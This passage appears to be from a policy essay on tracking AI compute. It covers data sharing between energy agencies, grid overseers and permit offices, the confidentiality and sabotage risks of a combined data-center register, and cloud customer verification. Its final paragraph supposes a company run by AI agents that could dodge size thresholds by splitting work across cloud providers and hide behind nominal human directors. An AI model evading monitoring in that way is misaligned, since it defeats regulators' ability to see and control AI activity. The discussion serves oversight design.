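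Sharing data between agencies would make that comparison possible. At present, the declaration might be at EIA, the bill at a utility and the generator permit at a state office. EIA has promised respondents confidentiality, so Congress might have to create a separate register that regulators could use. NERC and state permit offices could more easily give EIA their lists of sites, which would help it find missing respondents without exposing anyone's answers.

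Some objections to sharing are serious. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to users of thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A combined file would also be useful to a saboteur, because it would include sites that no outsider had found. Hiding the locations of large data centers offers little protection, though, since anyone can buy satellite images of them. Regulators could reduce the risk by publishing only names, locations and approximate capacity.

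These changes would cover the company run by AI agents only if they extended to cloud customers. Miotti and colleagues, among others, would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for infrastructure companies to share data with independent monitors. A customer could avoid a size threshold by splitting its work among several providers, so someone would again have to total its use across them. Even with a complete record of the company's legal name, its directors and the number of chips it rents, an investigator would still have to find out whether those directors make the decisions.
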